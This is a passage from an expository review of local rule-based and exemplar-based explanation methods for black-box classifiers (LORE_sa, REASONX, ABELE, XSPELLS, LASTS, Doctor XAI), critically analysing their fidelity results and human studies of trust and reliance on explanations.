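The second step is looser than LORE_sa's formal test, so if a clerk fixes age at 22, it keeps the paths that allow any age up to 25. REASONX also requires each case to have exactly one job, which rules out impossible combinations of one-hot columns.

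Constraints between features make more realistic questions possible. Suppose the 22-year-old clerk, with an income of 800 and no car, expects to stay a clerk and to earn at most 25 more each year:

income′ − 800 ≤ 25 · (age′ − 22)

The path for young clerks with incomes above 900 is now impossible, because the clerk's income can reach at most 875 by the age of 25. The two remaining paths are to get a car and apply after turning 25, or to wait until the income exceeds 1,500, when the clerk will be just over 50. LORE would have returned only an income above 900 or another job.

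REASONX can measure which case is closest by the L₁ distance, which adds up the changes in all features, or the L∞ distance, which takes the largest single change. Both scale each numerical feature by its range and count any change of category as 1. A new car therefore counts as much as moving from the lowest income on record to the highest. If ages run from 18 to 90 and incomes from 0 to 10,000, the car option has an L₁ distance of about 1.04 and waiting until 50 has one of about 0.46. The clerk would probably disagree with this ranking. However, REASONX returns the closest case for every path, so both options would appear. State and colleagues also warn that the closest change isn't always the easiest.

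When the tree is a surrogate, REASONX can also test a counterfactual rule on the black box. It draws 10,000 cases uniformly from the region that the rule and constraints describe, and reports how often the black box gives the class that the rule predicts. LORE_sa checks only one instance per rule. The test works only if the region fixes every categorical and ordinal feature and sets limits on the numerical ones. Uniform sampling also ignores correlations between features.

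Queries can cover two models at once. State and colleagues split the Adult dataset into halves and trained a tree on each, to imitate a model before and after retraining. For one person, the first tree required a capital gain above 5,095.5 for the higher income class, and the second required one above 5,119. Someone who relied on the first rule and reached 5,100 would fall short of the second threshold. A user can query both trees together to find changes that work for both, but only once the new model exists.

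State and colleagues compared REASONX with Anchors using a global surrogate tree for an XGBoost model on the Adult dataset. With a required precision of .95, the anchors had on average 2.66 conditions, a precision of .930 and a coverage of .174. Rules from a tree of depth three had on average 2.97 conditions, a precision of .979 and a coverage of .694, but REASONX found them for only 70% of the cases.

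They also compared REASONX with DiCE, which searches for diverse counterfactual instances. The closest case from REASONX had an average L₁ distance of .065, against .82 to 1.04 for DiCE. DiCE found an answer for every person and REASONX for 96%. The reported results don't include how many of the REASONX cases the XGBoost model would have put in the other class. These cases lie just past the surrogate's threshold, where LORE's counterfactual instances often fail, so the difference in distance may overstate REASONX's advantage.

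### Faithful trees without a counterfactual rule

For the five-dataset test in the first section, State and colleagues fitted each local tree to 10,000 neighbours. They held all categorical and ordinal features fixed and varied the numerical ones by up to one standard deviation. These are the results for the five datasets, with the number of fixed features added:

| Dataset | Features held fixed | Fidelity | Cases with a counterfactual rule | L₁ distance, local tree | L₁ distance, global tree |
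|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 4 of 8 | .946 | 100% | .084 | .361 |
| South German Credit | 17 of 20 | .952 | 65% | .121 | .655 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0 of 10 | .874 | 100% | .018 | .018 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 3 of 11 | .994 | 96% | .035 | .118 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 8 of 14 | .991 | 80% | .085 | .733 |

Every case had a counterfactual rule in the dataset with the lowest fidelity, while 20% and 35% of cases had none in two datasets with higher fidelity. When the model denies every neighbour of a case, a tree with a single "deny" leaf matches the model perfectly on that neighbourhood but has no path to a grant, so it gives no counterfactual rule.

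The number of fixed features supports State and colleagues' view that the neighbourhoods were too narrow. Only three of the 20 features in South German Credit could change, and the two datasets with the largest share of fixed features had the most missing rules.

The same design helps to explain why the local trees have short distances. Their counterfactuals can't change a category, which would add a full point to the distance, and the trees' thresholds must lie within the narrow neighbourhood. Cases far from the boundary are also the most likely to have no local rule, and are then left out of the average. The global trees produced counterfactuals for some of these harder cases.

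Counting how many neighbours receive each decision before fitting the tree would reveal the problem. If one class is missing, the software could widen the search or report that it found no boundary nearby. Another remedy is to search separately for neighbours with the opposite decision, as LORE does. State and colleagues describe LORE's generator as a natural extension of their own.

### The LORE_sa software in 2026

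The Pisa group's KDD Lab still maintains a Python package called LORE_sa. Its PyPI page, *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*, lists version 1.1.3, released in June 2026 under a permissive open-source licence. The package works with classifiers from the common machine-learning libraries and can generate synthetic neighbours with a genetic method, a faster random one or a mixture of the two. Besides the rules, it returns feature-importance scores and a fidelity figure for each case.

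The package has the 2022 method's name and the label "Stable & Actionable", but its documentation page cites the 2018 paper. The page's example of a custom configuration uses a single surrogate tree, and the page doesn't mention merging several trees, constraints on counterfactuals or multi-label classifiers. A bank that installs the package because of the stability results for LORE_sa should check which surrogate it is running, and generate a few explanations more than once to see how much they change.

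## Images, text, time series and medical histories

Individual pixels, unlike the columns of a loan application, mean little to a reader. A tree fitted to them might produce a rule that is accurate but hard to interpret, such as "if pixel 412 is darker than 90, then cat". The Pisa group has dealt with this in two ways. LORE_sa cuts an image or a text into parts and treats each part as a yes-or-no feature. Several related methods compress the input into a short list of numbers, fit the tree to those numbers, and show the user examples instead of the rule.

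### Parts that are present or absent

Guidotti and colleagues took LORE_sa's encoding from LIME. For an image, the software groups adjacent, similar pixels into patches called superpixels. Each patch becomes a feature that is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is blank. For a text, each word becomes a feature that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is removed. The genetic search can then only remove or restore patches or words, and the rest of the method works as it does for a table.

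In one example, a random forest correctly classified a handwritten 9. The factual rule attributed the decision to the presence of three patches, and under one counterfactual rule the forest would have classified the image as a 4 if a particular patch had been blank. This is plausible because a 9 with a gap at the top of its loop looks much like a 4. LIME coloured the patches for and against the decision but did not show which other digit the negative patches supported.

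In another example, a neural network classified a newsgroup post as "atheism". LORE_sa's factual rule listed words that occurred together in the post, and its counterfactual rules listed words whose absence would have changed the class to "christian". LIME gave "edu", "com" and "religion" negative weights for "atheism", which Guidotti and colleagues regard as agreeing with LORE_sa. The anchor included "religion" and "religious" among its conditions for "atheism", along with less meaningful words. "Edu" and "com" probably come from e-mail addresses, so the network may have learned to use clues about the writer as well as the content of the post.

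This encoding only allows deletions, so a counterfactual can't add a word or a stroke. Adding "not" would make "The film is good" negative, but deleting words can't. Deletion also produces inputs that nobody would write or draw, such as "the is good" or a digit with a blank square. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that the generated cases may not be realistic images or texts. Independent mutation of a table's features produces some implausible applicants, but here nearly every neighbour has words or patches missing. If the forest's prediction changes when a patch is removed, the cause may be the missing stroke or the unfamiliar hole, and the rule doesn't show which.

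### Neighbours in a latent space

More natural changes can be made with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and a small autoencoder might represent it with four. To rebuild many digits from so few numbers, the networks have to capture how digits usually vary, such as in their slant or the shape of a loop. The possible lists of numbers form the latent space. Changing the numbers slightly and decoding the result should give a somewhat different digit rather than the same digit with a patch missing.

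The explanation methods that use a latent space share these steps:

1. Encode the case as a point in latent space.
2. Generate other points around it.
3. Decode each point into an image, text or series.
4. Ask the black box to classify the decoded versions.
5. Fit a decision tree to the latent numbers, using the black box's answers as labels.
6. Find the path that the case follows and, in some methods, the counterfactual paths too.
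7. Use these paths to select points, decode them, and show the results as exemplars and counter-exemplars.

The tree still yields rules, but people can't interpret them. The factual rule for an image of a 9 might be "z₂ > 0.7 and z₄ ≤ −1.1", but the autoencoder's latent variables have no names and may not each correspond to anything a person would recognise. The user therefore sees a few examples and has to work out what they have in common.

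This is a weaker kind of explanation than the clerk's rule. If all five exemplars of a 9 slant to the right, the user can't tell whether the slant affects the black box's prediction or is a coincidence. With a readable rule, the user could at least check whether the tree tested the slant. The user also can't directly state constraints such as "keep my age fixed", because the latent numbers have no names.

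### Example images and a saliency map

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) applies this procedure to image classifiers. Its method, ABELE, generates latent neighbours with LORE's genetic algorithm and, like LORE, selects counterfactual paths by the number of violated conditions.

ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which adds a discriminator network to the usual encoder and decoder. During training, the discriminator learns to distinguish encoded images from random points drawn from a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Random points from that distribution should then decode into plausible images. ABELE also uses the discriminator to score each candidate between 0 and 1, and by default discards those below 0.5. The score depends only on the latent point, not the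 decoded image, so this filter can reject a point from an unusual part of the latent space but not a blurred image produced by a poor decoder.

To produce the final examples, ABELE draws new latent points, keeps those that satisfy a rule and pass the filter, and decodes them. As described, this step relies on the tree's rule for the class and doesn't query the black box again. The black box might therefore assign a counter-exemplar a different class from the one the rule predicts, as can happen with LORE's counterfactual instances. Querying the black box once more for each image would prevent this.

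ABELE also returns a saliency map, a picture that marks the areas of the image that matter to the decision. For each pixel *i*, the map holds the median difference between the image *x* and its exemplars *e*:

s[i] = median(x[i] − e[i])

If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the image and 190, 205 and 60 in three exemplars, the differences are 10, −5 and 140, and the map's value is the median, 10. Guidotti and colleagues interpret large positive or negative values as areas that can change while the image keeps its class, and values near zero as areas that must stay the same. The first interpretation is reasonable, because the exemplars differ from the image there and keep its class. But a value near zero doesn't show that an area must stay the same, because changes that don't appear in the exemplars might also preserve the class. For example, the corners of a digit image are blank in every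 exemplar, yet a small dot in one corner might make no difference to the classifier.

The printed examples are easier to interpret than the map. The network still classified images very close to a 4 as a 9, as long as the top of the loop was closed. It classified a counter-exemplar with a gap there as a 4. ABELE can also decode a series of points on the line between the case and a counter-exemplar, so the user can watch a boot turn into a trainer and see where the label changes.

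The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The autoencoders had 4, 8 and 16 latent numbers respectively. Each method was again scored on its own neighbours. ABELE's tree had higher fidelity than LIME's linear model for random forests on all three datasets. LIME had slightly higher average fidelity for neural networks, though its scores varied much more. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that ABELE is more faithful, but on average fidelity this holds only for the forests.

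They also measured the similar-case instability of the saliency maps, using similar images with the same predicted class. These are the averages for neural networks, where lower is better. "Gradient map" is a method that calculates how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel and needs access to the network's internals:

| Dataset | ABELE | LIME | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | .380 | 1.475 | .391 |
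| Clothing | .451 | 1.618 | .413 |
| CIFAR-10 | .575 | 1.919 | .471 |

ABELE was far more stable than LIME and about as stable as the gradient map. The stability scores were almost the same when the researchers added random noise to an image instead of choosing a similar one. They attribute this to the autoencoder, since autoencoders can remove noise from images. However, if a classifier reacts to a fine texture that the autoencoder smooths away, ABELE's explanation will be stable but leave out the texture.

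In another test, they painted over the pixels with the lowest saliency values and checked whether the network kept its decision. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 with every colour of paint. On the digits, it was among the best with grey or white paint but did badly with black. The procedure doesn't really suit ABELE's map, where the lowest values mark areas that appear only in the exemplars, the highest mark areas that appear only in the image, and the values in between mark the supposedly essential areas. The paint therefore covers essential areas before it reaches some of the dispensable ones.

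Guidotti and colleagues used a simple algorithm in place of human participants, which gave each new image the label of the most similar example. With one to four examples, the algorithm labelled more images correctly using ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars than using real images chosen by two standard selection methods. With more examples, one of those methods did better than ABELE. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) and *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) later applied ABELE to skin lesions. The next section covers ABELE's trials with users.

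### Example sentences for short texts

*Explaining Sentiment Classification* (Lampridis and colleagues, 2020) introduces XSPELLS, which adapts the approach for images to tweets and other short texts. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder maps each text to a small cloud of points instead of a single one. This fills gaps in the latent space, so a random point is more likely to decode into something like a sentence.

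XSPELLS draws 600 random latent points instead of running a genetic search. It keeps the 200 closest to the text, decodes them into sentences and classifies these with the black box. If one class makes up less than 40% of the sentences, it can add points interpolated between members of that class. After fitting the tree, it returns five exemplars, five counter-exemplars and the five most frequent words in each group.

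The exemplars are the closest neighbours that share the text's leaf and class. The counter-exemplars are neighbours outside that leaf that the black box assigns to another class. The tree agrees with the black box on about 98% of the neighbours, so excluding the text's leaf removes at most a handful of candidates. XSPELLS would find nearly the same counter-exemplars without the tree, by taking the closest sentences with a different label. They are still valid, because the black box has already classified them.

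Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, dealt with the problem that the five closest counter-exemplars may be near-copies of each other. For a text at latent point *z*, they look for a set *S* of counter-exemplars that maximises:

h(S) = |⋃ N(a)| − λ · Σ d(a, z), with λ = 1/(2d₀)

*N(a)* contains a counter-exemplar *a* and the four other candidates nearest to it, so the first term is the number of candidates the set covers. The second term penalizes distance from the text, and *d₀* is the distance of the closest candidate. The algorithm adds one counter-exemplar at a time and doubles the penalty when choosing, so the gain from adding *a* is the number of newly covered candidates minus d(a, z)/d₀.

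The closest candidate covers five and has a distance penalty of 1, so its gain is 4. A near-copy 1.1 times as far away that covers only one new candidate would have a gain of −0.1, so the algorithm would reject it. A very different sentence three times as far away that covers five new candidates would have a gain of 2, so the algorithm would accept it.

The algorithm has a loose mathematical guarantee that the coverage minus the penalty will be at least half the best set's coverage minus that set's full penalty. If the best set covers 20 candidates with a penalty of 8, its score is 12, but the guaranteed score is only 2. In the experiments, the new selection scored higher than taking the closest candidates. But the score was *h*, which only the new method is designed to maximise, so the result doesn't show that readers learn more from the more varied sentences.

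The classifiers labelled one comment, "check out this video on youtube", as spam. For a random forest, LIME gave the highest weights to "check" and "out", and the anchor was "out" and "youtube". XSPELLS returned exemplars such as "please subscribe me for the wet seal" and, with another autoencoder and a neural network, "check out my black dubstep video". These exemplars suggest that the classifiers treat requests for attention as spam, even when the requests use words that aren't in the comment. LIME can't show this because it only uses the comment's own words. Anchors can replace words with suggestions from a language model, and this produced "check out movie trailers on youtube" but also "file out play list on youtube".

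Lampridis and colleagues compared fidelity on five datasets of hate speech, film reviews, YouTube comments, political statements and questions. XSPELLS scored between .97 and .99 on every dataset, and LIME scored between .21 and .71. LIME's lowest score is suspicious because there were only two classes. If a surrogate agreed with the black box 21% of the time, reversing its predictions would raise agreement to 79%, so the figure may not be a rate of agreement. LIME scored .21 for a neural network on the film reviews, but it had scored .91 for the same combination in the 2020 paper, two years earlier.

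XSPELLS's own scores are not very informative either, because the researchers tested each tree on the same 200 neighbours they used to fit it. With 500 or more latent numbers to choose from, a tree can fit almost any labelling of so few neighbours, even a random one.

The XSPELLS evaluation, like the ABELE study, replaced human readers with an algorithm that copied the label of the most similar example. The algorithm predicted the black box's label for a text more accurately from XSPELLS's examples than from randomly chosen real texts, especially when it had few examples. This comparison favours XSPELLS, because its examples come from the text's neighbourhood while the real texts could come from anywhere. Comparing XSPELLS's examples with the closest real texts of each class would have been a harder test.

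### When the autoencoder reconstructs badly

All the latent methods assume that the decoded neighbours resemble the case. *Explaining Sentiment Classification* lists as a limitation that XSPELLS's performance depends strictly on its autoencoder, and the 2022 paper reports the figures needed to test this.

Lampridis and colleagues encoded and decoded each text, then measured reconstruction error as the cosine distance between the weighted word counts of the original and decoded texts. An error of 0 means the two texts have the same words in the same proportions, and 1 means they have no words in common. They first trained an autoencoder on other texts from the same dataset, but abandoned it because its error was about 0.95 at best for both hate speech and film reviews.

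They used two replacements. One was the same kind of autoencoder, but trained on data that included the texts to be explained. The other was Optimus, a larger autoencoder pretrained on Wikipedia, which they adjusted using other texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Error, trained on the texts themselves | Error, Optimus | Fidelity, trained on the texts themselves | Fidelity, Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
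| Hate speech | .26 | .95 | .98 | .97 |
| Film reviews | .58 | .95 | .97 | .97 |
| YouTube comments | .41 | .76 | .98 | .98 |
| Political statements | .59 | .92 | .98 | .97 |
| Questions | .33 | .80 | .99 | .97 |

The fidelity columns are for random forests. Fidelity hardly changed, even where Optimus returned a text with almost none of the original words. This is expected because fidelity compares the tree with the black box on the decoded sentences, whether or not those sentences are related to the case. A user therefore can't tell from a high score whether the explanation is about the right text.

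Lampridis and colleagues argue that Optimus produces sentences with similar meanings but different words. A word-based measure would miss that similarity. Some of their examples, such as the one about the dubstep video, support this argument, but others don't. For the question "what is money made of", the exemplars included "what s the third largest city in america".

The first autoencoder's low errors are realistic for a developer who wants to examine a fixed set of texts and can train on all of them. They are a poor guide to errors on new comments. The 2020 paper describes training the autoencoder on texts separate from those it explains, but reports errors of .26 for hate speech and .59 for film reviews. These almost match the .26 and .58 of the autoencoder trained on the texts themselves, and are far below .95. The autoencoder in the original experiments may therefore also have been trained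 on the texts being explained.

ABELE's autoencoders have a similar problem with photographs. On CIFAR-10, the typical error per pixel was 20.3 for images in the autoencoder's training data and 45.1 for other images. For digits, it rose only from 39.8 to 43.6. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an error of 45 is almost 18% of the full range. Reconstruction error also distorts the saliency map, which subtracts decoded exemplars from the original image. Even if an exemplar matched the image exactly in latent space, its decoded version would differ from the image by the reconstruction error, and the map would show that difference as an area that can safely change. Subtracting the exemplars from the image's reconstruction instead would remove most of this effect.

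Researchers developing competing text methods have found the same weakness in XSPELLS's outputs. *XPROAX* (2021) gives "lousy range only" and "every i may" as examples of XSPELLS sentences with little or no connection to the input. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023), XSPELLS returned generic sentences for a restaurant-style review in which the word "bland" decided the outcome, and a text version of ABELE returned mostly identical examples. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) attributes such results to naive sampling of the latent space, which produces neighbours that are either too similar to one another or too far from the text. The developers of rival methods selected these examples, but they are consistent with the reconstruction errors that XSPELLS's own developers measured.

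Before relying on any of these explanations, a user could look at the reconstruction of the case and run the black box on it. If the class changes, the neighbourhood is centred on the wrong kind of input. Even if the class stays the same, the explanation could be wrong, because the reconstruction of a spam comment can be a quite different comment that is also spam. Showing the reconstruction next to the exemplars would let the user judge whether it resembles the original.

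### Readable rules for time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat. *Explaining any time series classifier* (Spinnato, Pedreschi and Giannotti, 2020) presented LASTS, which Bodria et al. describe as a variation of ABELE. LASTS follows the usual latent steps to produce exemplar and counter-exemplar series, then adds a second tree to restore the readable rule that the other latent methods lose.

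The second tree learns from the decoded series and tests for shapelets, which are short stretches of curve that help to distinguish the classes. A standard way to test for a shapelet is to slide it along the series and record the smallest distance at any position:

d(s, x) = min over t of ‖x[t … t+L−1] − s‖

Here *s* is a shapelet of length *L*, and the series contains it if the distance is below a threshold. A rule for a heartbeat might be "if the series contains this sharp peak and does not contain this flat stretch, then normal", with the two curves drawn next to it. A counterfactual rule would specify which shapelet has to appear or disappear.

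Because the shapelet can match anywhere, the rule still applies if the heartbeat starts slightly later. Rules about individual time points can fail after such a shift. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) turns feature weights into rules about the values allowed at particular times, and compares them with anchors of the same form. One anchor required values slightly above zero around the 43rd and 50th points. The same curve starting five points later could break that rule without looking any different to a doctor. Time-point rules are better suited to series with a fixed alignment, such as electricity use by hour of the day.

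Making the rule readable adds another approximation. The latent tree imitates the black box, and the shapelet tree learns from examples that the latent tree helped to select. A high fidelity score for the latent tree therefore doesn't show that the rule the user reads is faithful, so that rule needs its own test against the black box. The autoencoder also limits which shapelets the shapelet tree can find. If a classifier detects a heart problem from a spike lasting a few milliseconds and the decoder smooths such spikes away, the rule will have to use some other feature.

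The later version by Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, also handles several measurements recorded at once. It returns a saliency map, example series, and factual and counterfactual rules about subsequences. Spinnato and colleagues report that its explanations are faithful, stable and interpretable. Returning all three helps the user, because a conflict between the map and the rule would suggest that one of them is wrong.

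*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for time series, groups LASTS with several other latent-space methods and also covers families that don't need an autoencoder. Native Guide, for example, finds the nearest real series in another class and copies a stretch of it into the case. The rest of the case is unchanged, so there is no reconstruction error, although the join may look unnatural. Two of LASTS's developers, Spinnato and Guidotti, have also taken a different approach in *MASCOTS* (Płudowski et al., 2025), which proposes counterfactual explanations in symbolic form.

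### Diagnoses over several hospital visits

LORE_sa can handle a medical record's list of symptoms by encoding each symptom as present or absent, but this encoding ignores when each symptom occurred. In one example, a random forest assigned two disease labels to a record. LORE_sa found that the forest would have assigned only one if "cough" were absent and either "pneumonia" were absent or "hypertrophy" were present.

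*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) explains classifiers that use a patient's whole history. Each history is a sequence of visits, each recorded as a list of diagnosis codes from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. The method uses the ICD-9 hierarchy, rather than an autoencoder, to determine which changes to a history make sense. In this hierarchy, codes 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4 are specific disorders grouped under code 276, which covers disorders of fluid and acid-base balance.

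The method first looks for real patients similar to the one whose prediction it has to explain. It compares two codes by their positions in the hierarchy:

similarity = 2 · d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2 · d(L, R))

*L* is the lowest category that contains both codes, *R* is the root of the hierarchy, and *d* counts the steps between two positions. If category 276 is three steps below the root and both codes are one step below 276, their similarity is 6/8, or .75. Two codes that share only the root have a similarity of 0. To compare two visits, Doctor XAI finds the edits with the smallest total weight that turn one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code with a similar one has a low weight (here .25), while adding or deleting one has a weight of 1. A standard algorithm for sequences that run at different speeds then combines these totals into a distance between patients.

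Next, Doctor XAI makes synthetic patients by removing whole groups of related diagnoses from the real ones. Panigutti and colleagues give this example of a patient with four visits:

| Visit | Original codes | After removing group 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

The patient has seven different codes, so there are 128 ways to keep or remove them, most of which leave closely related diagnoses behind. Sorting the codes into three groups reduces this to eight ways, which show how the black box responds when general conditions are removed. This is more sensible than blanking a patch of an image, but it can still produce unrealistic records. The synthetic patient above has no diagnoses at the first visit, while real visits in the study's data had 13 codes on average.

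Decision trees take tabular input, so Doctor XAI turns each medical code's history into one number. An appearance at the last visit adds .5, one at the visit before that adds .25, and the amount keeps halving for earlier visits. A code that appears only at the last and third-to-last visits has a value of .625, and no other pattern of visits gives the same number. The tree then predicts the whole set of diagnoses at once, and the patient's path through the tree gives a factual rule.

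In the published example, one condition was that code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, had a value above .12. Since the third-to-last visit contributes .125, Panigutti and colleagues translate this as the code having appeared at least once in the last three visits. Other thresholds are harder to put into words. A value of at least .375 would mean that the code appeared at the last visit, or at both of the two preceding visits. The encoding also makes it hard to express the order of two diagnoses. Checking whether kidney failure came before the infection requires comparing two columns, which an ordinary tree can only approximate, as when it compares income with loan amount.

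The black box in the experiments was Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. The researchers trained it on records of 7,499 intensive-care patients in Boston, with 272 groups of diagnoses as possible outputs, and explained its ten most likely predictions for 1,000 patients. Its top ten included 35% of the diagnoses that followed, compared with 38% for a simple rule that repeated the patient's most frequent past diagnoses. The experiments are still a valid test of the explanations, but a doctor would have little reason to want explanations of predictions this weak.

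They compared the full method with a version that used the hierarchy only to find similar patients, and another that didn't use it at all. Both of these generated synthetic patients by drawing each column from a normal distribution. For each version, they fitted one tree to the *k* nearest real patients and another to synthetic ones, and measured fidelity (F1) on synthetic patients that they had held out:

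| Version | k = 10: real | k = 10: synthetic | k = 30: real | k = 30: synthetic | k = 50: real | k = 50: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | .81 | .89 | .77 | .85 | .12 | .79 |
| Hierarchy for similarity only | .70 | .73 | .67 | .62 | .10 | .76 |
| No hierarchy | .71 | .77 | .69 | .47 | .68 | .78 |

The full method had the highest fidelity for every *k*, and because fidelity was measured on held-out neighbours, this is better evidence than the scores for LORE and XSPELLS. But each version was tested on its own kind of synthetic patient. Removing a few groups of codes creates fewer distinct patterns than changing every column at random, so the full method may have had an easier task. Panigutti and colleagues write that synthetic patients improved fidelity for all values of *k*, but this isn't true of the other two versions at *k* = 30. The drop to .12 and .10 with 50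 real patients is strange, because more training data should not normally make a tree so much worse.

The study's second measure, the hit score, does not reflect that collapse and never fell below .93. It is the share of labels on which the tree and the black box agree for the patient being explained. The black box predicts ten of the 272 possible labels, so a tree that predicted no diagnoses would score 262/272, or .96. A tree that predicted ten wrong diagnoses would disagree on 20 labels and score 252/272, or .93, the same as the two trees with fidelities of .12 and .10.

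## Studies with people

A rule can score well on every measure described so far and still not help its reader, and people don't necessarily understand a rule because it is short. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues left human comprehension to future work. Researchers have since studied users of Doctor XAI and ABELE, and another group has tested hand-written rules that resemble LORE's. None of these studies showed participants the factual and counterfactual rules that LORE extracts for tabular data, alone or next to anchors.

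Suppose a loan officer sees advice from the bank's classifier and an explanation of it. Trust is what the officer reports on a questionnaire, reliance is how far the officer's decisions move towards the advice, and accuracy is how often the final decisions are right. These can change independently. If the advice is wrong, more reliance lowers accuracy, even if the explanation correctly describes why the classifier gave that advice.

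### Contrastive rules for insulin advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that used the explanations closest to LORE's. Volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. A fictitious system advised them based on factors such as planned exercise, sleep and temperature.

One group saw rules that gave the condition that led to the advice and the condition that would have changed it, much like a factual rule paired with a counterfactual one. A second group saw two past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been. A third group saw no explanations.

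In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then faced 30 new situations, predicted what the system would advise and named the factor that would decide it. Another 45 people took part in the second experiment, which measured how often they followed the advice and how often they chose the correct dose. These are the results compared with no explanation:

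| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | better | no significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Self-rated understanding | higher | no significant difference |
| Following the advice | more often | more often |
| Correct decisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Rules helped people see which factor mattered, but did not help them predict the system's advice. The task may have been too easy to show a difference. Even without explanations, participants named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Each factor also changed the insulin dose in only one direction (more exercise always lowered it), so common sense may often have been enough.

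Participants who saw rules felt they understood the system better. But their self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−.007) and only a weak, non-significant correlation with naming the right factor (.19). Self-ratings would therefore be a poor test of whether LORE's users understand a rule.

In the second experiment, the system's thresholds differed slightly from the correct ones. For example, it lowered the dose when planned exercise exceeded 20 minutes, although the correct limit was 17. Participants practised on 18 situations and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The system's advice was right in 12 of the 18 situations. Participants then made 30 decisions while they could see the advice.

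The evidence that explanations made people follow the advice is strong for examples (p < .001) but borderline for rules (p = .049). The result for rules also depends on excluding one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. With about 15 people in each group, excluding the one who most resisted the advice can noticeably change the result.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is incorrect, but they measured how often participants followed advice without separating right advice from wrong. Their results still support the conclusion indirectly. Participants had only two doses to choose from, so each extra piece of advice they followed added a correct decision if the advice was right and removed one if it was wrong. If someone follows four more pieces of advice and makes the same number of correct decisions, two of the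 four must have been wrong. Correct decisions rose slightly in the experiment, so slightly more than half of the extra advice participants followed may have been right.

The rules could hardly have helped participants spot the system's mistakes, because a limit of 20 minutes looks wrong only to someone who already knows it should be 17. Similarly, a loan officer who reads "income at most 900, deny" can't tell from the rule whether 900 is a sensible limit.

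Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so the rules were short and always described the system correctly. LORE's rules average four or five conditions and sometimes misdescribe the black box, which probably makes them harder to use. The researchers also mention an earlier evaluation in which people over-relied on a system when its explanations included too many factors, and relied on themselves when they included too few. However, their own participants were healthy volunteers with an invented system, and people who use a real one every day might learn more from its rules.

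### Clinicians and Doctor XAI

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, used Doctor XAI in an online experiment. They read a patient's medical history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, from 0 to 100%. They then saw the prediction of the black box, Doctor AI, and gave a second estimate.

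Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation, in random order. The explanation used blue for past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and yellow for missing diagnoses that would have changed it. A short text summarised both.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

*I* is the initial estimate, *F* is the final one and *A* is the advice. The advice was always 100%, so a nurse who moved from 40% to 58% would score 18/60, or .30. The median was .31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = .002). The score can't be negative, so a median of 0 means that at least half of the participants ignored the advice completely when it came without an explanation. (A nurse who moved away from the advice, from 40% to 22%, would also score .30, though this was probably rare.)

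The explanation therefore increased reliance, but it did not significantly change participants' stated trust (p = .88), their confidence in their estimates (p = .87) or their intention to use the system (p = .08). A study of 28 people could easily miss a small effect on any of these. Participants who had a higher opinion of the explanation also reported more trust in the system (a correlation of .77), but this may only mean that some people liked the whole system more than others did.

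The participants' comments help explain the mixed result. After seeing the prediction alone, 54% asked for an explanation, but most of them were unsatisfied with the one they received. One doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that it took a lot of time to interpret. Others suggested a version in ordinary language and asked to see the time between visits. Many comments about both interfaces expressed fear that the system would replace human judgement.

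Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients whose heart attacks Doctor AI had correctly predicted, so the study can't show whether the explanation improved accuracy in general. Any move towards the advice was an improvement, and participants had no false alarms to reject. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest that the extra reliance might reflect automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestions too readily.

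It is also unclear whether the explanation's content persuaded anyone, because the interface with the explanation had more text, more colour and more to explore than the one without. A third version that highlighted diagnoses at random would have shown how much of the effect came from seeing anything that looked like a reason.

A follow-up paper, *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* (2023), describes a test of a first prototype with healthcare providers, whose feedback was meant to guide a redesign. It reports evidence that explanations increase users' trust. In the 2022 experiment, however, only advice-taking rose, which the researchers interpreted as implicit trust. To show that a redesign helps, they would have to compare the old and new interfaces, preferably on cases that include some wrong predictions.

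### Skin lesions and ABELE

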